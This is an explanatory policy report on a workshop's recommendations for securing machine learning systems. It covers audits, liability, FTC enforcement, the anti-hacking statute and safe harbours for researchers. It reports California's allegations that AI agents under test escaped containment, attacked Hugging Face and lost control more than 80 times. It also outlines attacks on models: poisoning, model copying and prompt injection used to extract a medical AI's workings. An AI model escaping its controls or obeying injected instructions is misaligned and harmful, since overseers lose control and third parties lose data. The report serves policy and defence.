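Recommendation 2.2 asks for a culture of security at every stage of development, because information about attacks is of little use to a company that can no longer change its model. For example, Musser and colleagues noted that most machine learning libraries prepare images for a model using methods that an attacker can exploit, although safer ones are easily available. A model trained on images prepared in one way needs substantial retraining to work well on images prepared in another, so a team that considers security only after training may have to redo much of its work.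 Musser and colleagues wanted companies to include adversarial machine learning specialists throughout product development, so that product teams would not treat security as somebody else's job.

Recommendation 2.3 concerns transparency. Many participants wanted developers to tell people when a high-risk system is assessing them and to disclose important trade-offs, such as accuracy given up for security. Knowing about these trade-offs could help someone challenge a wrongly refused loan. Musser and colleagues suggested that developers also document the defences they used in training and, ideally, why they chose them.

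Such details can help attackers choose their methods, which is one reason not to publish every flaw. Useful disclosure is still possible. For example, a bank can tell applicants that protecting its model made the model less accurate, without revealing which false statements on an application would fool it.

### Public tools, test beds and audits

Security also takes more effort than many product teams expect. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes "two lines of code", while adding defences can take hundreds. Existing libraries made it easy to build hundreds of kinds of model, but few had much support for common defences. Musser and colleagues expected industry to underinvest in security, so in recommendation 4.2 they asked governments to spend more of their AI research money on security, including on free tools that engineers can add to their products.

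The research was also a poor guide to which defences engineers needed. By some counts, adversarial machine learning made up less than 1% of academic AI research, and much of that concerned adversarial examples. Researchers often assumed that an attacker could change individual pixels in an image, but someone who puts tape on a stop sign can change only the sign itself. Recommendation 4.1 is that researchers work with security practitioners, who know better what attackers can reach. The résumé study is a good example, because academics worked with a recruitment company on its real data, though nothing suggests that the workshop inspired it.

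DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already sponsored a project called GARD that produced public tools, including a virtual test bed, a toolbox and a dataset for comparing defences. More recently, MITRE has developed code that lets organisations rehearse prompt injection attacks on their own chatbots, and Cunningham and Dotter wrote in May 2026 that MITRE planned to release the code publicly. Companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase contributed to the wider project, so the project is not purely the public investment that the workshop wanted.

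Recommendation 4.3 is for governments to provide test beds or enable audits. Written standards are too general for a vendor to determine from them whether its particular model is secure. Musser and colleagues gave the example of NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, an ongoing voluntary test that developers can use to check their models for bias. They proposed that governments choose a few high-risk uses of AI and build audit tools that vendors could use to look for security flaws. Repeated tests would also show whether products were becoming harder to attack.

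Governments now do much more testing, but most of it differs from the kind discussed at the workshop. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute concentrate on the most capable general-purpose models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary security review of such models before release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *White House Executive Order on AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Security* (2026). Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that in October US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency recommended independent testing. Their guidance was also voluntary. It dealt largely with protecting other people's computers by keeping models from escaping the closed environments in which developers test them, while the workshop was concerned with attacks on the models themselves.

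Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds want mandatory federal standards and independent tests, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). Their letter focuses on advanced models.

Free software comes closest to the proposed audit tools. NIST offers Dioptra, which measures how attacks such as data poisoning affect a model, and the UK institute offers Inspect, a general framework for testing language models. A company that sells loan-scoring models can use Dioptra to attack its own product, but it still has to decide which attacks to try and how much failure is acceptable. A government test designed for lending could have specified both.

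## Relying on existing law for developers and attackers

The workshop preferred to rely on existing law to settle, for example, who pays when a loan applicant fools a lending model and whether the applicant has committed a crime. Musser and colleagues noted that the United States had no comprehensive AI statute and was unlikely to get one soon. Many older laws apply to AI, however, from consumer protection and civil rights statutes to rules on what listed companies must tell investors. The group wanted to extend cybersecurity law to cover insecure AI, much as it wanted to extend cybersecurity procedures to cover AI flaws.

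### Why courts rarely decide who is liable

Separate federal and state cybersecurity rules cover health records, financial data, critical infrastructure and the software that the federal government buys, but no general statute sets security standards for most companies' products. Victims therefore have to rely on older legal claims, such as negligence, product liability or breach of contract. According to Musser and colleagues, these almost never lead to a clear ruling on security failings.

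Suppose a thief fools a bank's fraud detector and empties a shop's account, and the shop wants to sue the company that made the detector. To win a negligence claim, the shop must show that the maker owed it a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and it is often uncertain whether a software maker owes one to a stranger. Under the economic loss rule, courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The bank has a contract with the maker, but such contracts usually disclaim warranties about how well the product works. In federal court, a plaintiff also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

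These obstacles matter less when someone is physically injured. If a self-driving car misreads a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, neither the economic loss rule nor standing requirements are likely to prevent a lawsuit. Existing law is weakest where AI attacks cause financial loss or expose private information.

Even so, the participants did not think it was time for a comprehensive liability statute. Musser and colleagues wrote that the law was not yet understood well enough to tell whether it needed major changes. Dempsey added that it was unclear what an AI security law would contain, or how it would differ from cybersecurity law in general. Their caution was reasonable, but if courts almost never rule on security failings, lawmakers will learn little by waiting for rulings, and regulators will have to clarify the law instead.

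### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers. For example, the FTC could accuse a company of deception for advertising a face recognition system as robust when the company could have foreseen that a printed pattern would defeat it. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. The FTC has argued that holding customers' data without "reasonable" security is unfair, and has brought scores of cases over lost data.

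When the workshop report appeared, none of those cases had directly concerned a vulnerable AI system. Musser and colleagues thought such a case was easy to imagine, especially over weaknesses that companies should expect because all machine learning models share them. Reasonable security is harder to define when nobody can fully remove a flaw. The FTC could still expect companies to take cheap precautions, such as hiding the exact scores that helped outsiders copy Proofpoint's spam filter.

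The agency's power over unfair security practices is also open to challenge. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case against a hotel company that hackers had breached, a federal appeals court held in essence that the power extends to cybersecurity. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court assumed this without deciding it, but threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable security without specifying what the laboratory had to do. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plants, the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make rules on some questions of major economic importance. Musser and colleagues thought the same reasoning might apply when an agency sues a company without first making a rule.

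The power to punish deception has a firmer legal basis, but it depends on what a company has claimed, so a company that makes no claims about security faces little risk from it.

Recommendation 3.1 is therefore that agencies with authority over cybersecurity should explain how that authority covers AI and set concrete minimum standards. Regulators had already done something similar for bias. The FTC had told companies how to use AI without breaking credit laws, and New York's financial regulator had warned life insurers about discriminatory algorithms. Guidance on AI security was much vaguer. A 2019 executive order required federal agencies to document any authority they might have to regulate AI, but many did not respond or gave superficial answers. The road safety agency's guidance on protecting cars from hackers mentioned machine learning only once, although much of its advice would apply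 to cars that use AI.

The *LabMD* ruling gives agencies a reason to follow this recommendation. A court is more likely to enforce an order requiring a lender to limit repeated queries to its credit model than one requiring it only to be reasonable.

### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has since used its existing powers to investigate leading AI companies. It opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic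 said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The marketing materials would help the FTC build a deception case by letting it compare the companies' promises with their practice. As the workshop expected, the agency needed no new statute to ask for any of this. But an investigation does not settle the doubts about the agency's power over unfair practices. Curi also did not report any attacks on either company's models.

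California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The case concerns what OpenAI's AI did to others rather than an attack on an AI. In July about 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that the agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them off the internet.

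The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of removing protections from models during experiments, missing signs that agents had escaped, and misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the state's claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI had obstructed its investigation. California still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed their controls, and said it was isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring.

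California relies on two general laws. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance protects rights that a whole community shares. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

Because the attorney general is enforcing state law on the public's behalf, he does not have to overcome the economic loss rule or show that California itself lost money. If an outsider poisoned a company's poorly protected model, a state could bring the same kind of case against the company. The suit therefore gives some support to the workshop's view that existing law can apply to insecure AI, although no court has yet accepted the argument.

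Florida is also testing negligence and strict product liability. It sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case is about harm to ChatGPT users, including children, not security, but a ruling on whether an AI developer owes its users a duty of care would matter to victims of insecure AI.

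The European Union chose to legislate. Musser and colleagues quoted a draft of its AI Act that required high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or performance. The draft listed data poisoning and adversarial examples as threats that developers should address "where appropriate". The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps this duty and adds tampering with ready-made components and attacks on confidentiality to the list of threats. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattack.

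Musser and colleagues considered the draft's security requirements very general. A lender reading them would learn that it must consider poisoning, but not how much poisoned data its model should withstand. A statute can establish that developers have a duty, which is often uncertain under US law, but someone still has to write the concrete standards requested in recommendation 3.1.

### The stop sign and the anti-hacking law

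The main US law against hackers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in the 1980s. Two of its provisions matter most for attacks on AI. The first prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. The second prohibits knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. The law defines "damage" broadly, as anything that impairs the integrity or availability of data, software or a whole system. Violations can be crimes, and victims can also sue.

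Neither provision clearly covers someone who puts tape on a stop sign to mislead a car's software. The attacker never logs in to the car or gets past a password, and the car's camera photographs the sign as it is supposed to. A prosecutor could argue that the tape impaired the integrity of the car's information. But the attacker sent nothing to the car in the ordinary sense, and the software works as it did before, even though it misreads the altered sign.

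Musser and colleagues thought that if the car hurt someone, prosecutors could probably still charge the attacker with a form of endangerment without much difficulty. If an attack on AI caused financial loss instead, prosecutors could often charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money by deception over electronic communications. These laws punish what the attacker did to the victim, so prosecutors don't have to prove that fooling a model counts as hacking.

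Two workshop participants had already examined how the CFAA applies to other attacks on AI. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, one of the organisers, and the lawyer Kendra Albert wrote *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) with Jonathon Penney and Bruce Schneier. They imagined a customer paying for an online image recognition service whose terms ban reverse engineering, disruption and copying. The customer can submit images and see the results, but cannot directly access the model or its training data.

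At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Four read the phrase broadly, so that breaking the terms of service could be enough, while three read it narrowly and required the user to get past a technical barrier to reach forbidden information. Siva Kumar and colleagues assessed each attack under both readings.

| Attack | Illegal access, narrow reading | Illegal access, broad reading | Illegal damage |
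|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an input to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Recovering sensitive features of the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Copying the model through queries | No | Possible | No |
| Making the model do a different task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
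| Tampering with a model before the victim downloads it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting ordinary flaws in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Supreme Court adopted the narrow reading of the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted. It held that a police officer who looked up information in a police database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database for his work. Someone who is allowed to use a computer system therefore does not break the CFAA's ban on exceeding authorised access merely by using the system's information for a forbidden purpose. The court did not decide whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can limit access.

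After *Van Buren*, the narrow reading of the CFAA is the better guide, and a customer who copies a model through ordinary queries has probably not violated the Act. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought this would improve security, because companies that could no longer threaten users with the CFAA for breaking their terms would have a reason to build technical defences. Criminals ignore terms of service anyway, but researchers who read them may abandon useful tests. A company that suffers a loss can still sue for breach of contract.

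The table predates prompt injection, which doesn't fit into a single row. An injection that made an assistant send spam would resemble making a model do a different task, which Siva Kumar and colleagues counted as damage. An injection that only revealed a chatbot's hidden instructions would be closer to copying a model, which they did not count as damage. The GitLab flaw is probably the clearest case, because it let an attacker get past a limit on who could read a private entry in an issue tracker.

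### Whether attacks on AI need their own crime

Recommendation 3.2 advises against amending anti-hacking laws for now. Musser and colleagues argued that malicious attacks on AI are probably already illegal under other laws, and that a new offence could easily be too broad, a long-standing problem with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

A ban on deliberately misleading an AI system might cover someone who wears sunglasses to avoid facial recognition, or website operators who plant instructions on their own pages to stop AI from copying them. Existing law may also cover more than people expect. Siva Kumar and colleagues considered poisoning likely to violate the damage provision, and their main example of it was Microsoft's chatbot Tay. On that view, some of the Twitter users who taught Tay to be abusive may have committed a federal crime.

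The argument is less convincing for attacks on privacy. Someone who uses a clinic's model to learn that a neighbour has diabetes may not have bypassed any technical barrier, damaged the model or taken any money. If the attacker broke the clinic's terms, the clinic could sue, but the neighbour has no contract with the attacker. Privacy law may require the clinic to protect its records better, but that wouldn't punish the attacker. A narrow ban on extracting personal data from models would fill this gap without affecting people who wear sunglasses.

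Musser and colleagues preferred to see how such questions "play out in the courts". The closest thing to a test came in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system that answers doctors' questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical. Unlike the suits against OpenAI, this one concerned an alleged attack on an AI system. OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using dozens of prompt injections to make the system reveal how it worked (Bloomberg Law, *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets*, 2025).

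OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) also included claims under the CFAA, copyright law, contract law and unfair competition law. OpenEvidence's lead lawyer, Stephen Broome, argued that the legal principles were not new, even if the techniques might be, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the CFAA does not apply to public websites.

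The case would have been an imperfect test of whether prompt injection is hacking, because OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and posing as a medical provider in Florida to get into the system. A court could have treated this as ordinary unauthorised access without deciding that question.

OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. It planned to pursue the same allegations in a separate case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, within days (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). A year later it settled with Doximity too (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

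None of the three cases reached a final judgment on whether prompt injection violates the CFAA, and no US court appears to have decided the question in another case. The suits support the workshop's view that victims can use other laws. They also show the drawback of waiting for courts, since companies can settle before a judge rules.

An appeals court has ruled on a related question, though the case was about an AI's access to a website, not an attack on an AI. Amazon objected that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as AI, which Amazon's terms required. In March 2026 a judge found that Amazon was likely to win under the CFAA and ordered Perplexity to stop (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August, reasoning that the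 customer who gives the agent a task accesses Amazon's computers, not the agent's developer (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

This reasoning is harder to apply when a prompt injection on a web page makes the agent buy something its user never wanted, because the user sent the agent to Amazon but the attacker chose the purchase. If a court decided that the attacker had accessed the account through the agent, the CFAA would cover a type of attack that is not in the table.

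### Protection for researchers

People who test AI systems to make them safer can face the same laws as attackers. In May 2022, two months before the workshop, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against people who intended and carried out good-faith security research. This removed much of the risk of federal prosecution, but a company can still sue, and a later administration can change the policy. The policy covers security research, so it may not protect someone who tests a hiring model for bias.

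Musser and colleagues pointed out that companies can reduce the risk themselves by inviting outsiders to test their products through disclosure programmes. A company can hardly claim that a test it authorised was unauthorised access. But this permission usually covers only the problems the company wants to hear about, and many companies exclude jailbreaks and harmful output.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed closing this gap with three practices from software security. Researchers would submit standardised flaw reports detailed enough for developers to reproduce the problem. Developers would run disclosure programmes and coordinate on flaws that affect many models. They would also offer safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the workshop report, was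 one of the proposal's many authors.

A safe harbour of this kind doesn't require Congress to amend the CFAA, so it fits with recommendation 3.2. A company can offer one by changing its terms, and companies that already promise not to sue security researchers could extend the promise to people who study bias or jailbreaks. But the promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tests a hospital's chatbot may need permission from both the hospital and the developer of the underlying model.

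The US government has been reluctant to provide broader protection. Copyright law prohibits bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, and OpenEvidence's copyright claim shows that companies may use this law against people who probe an AI system. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.
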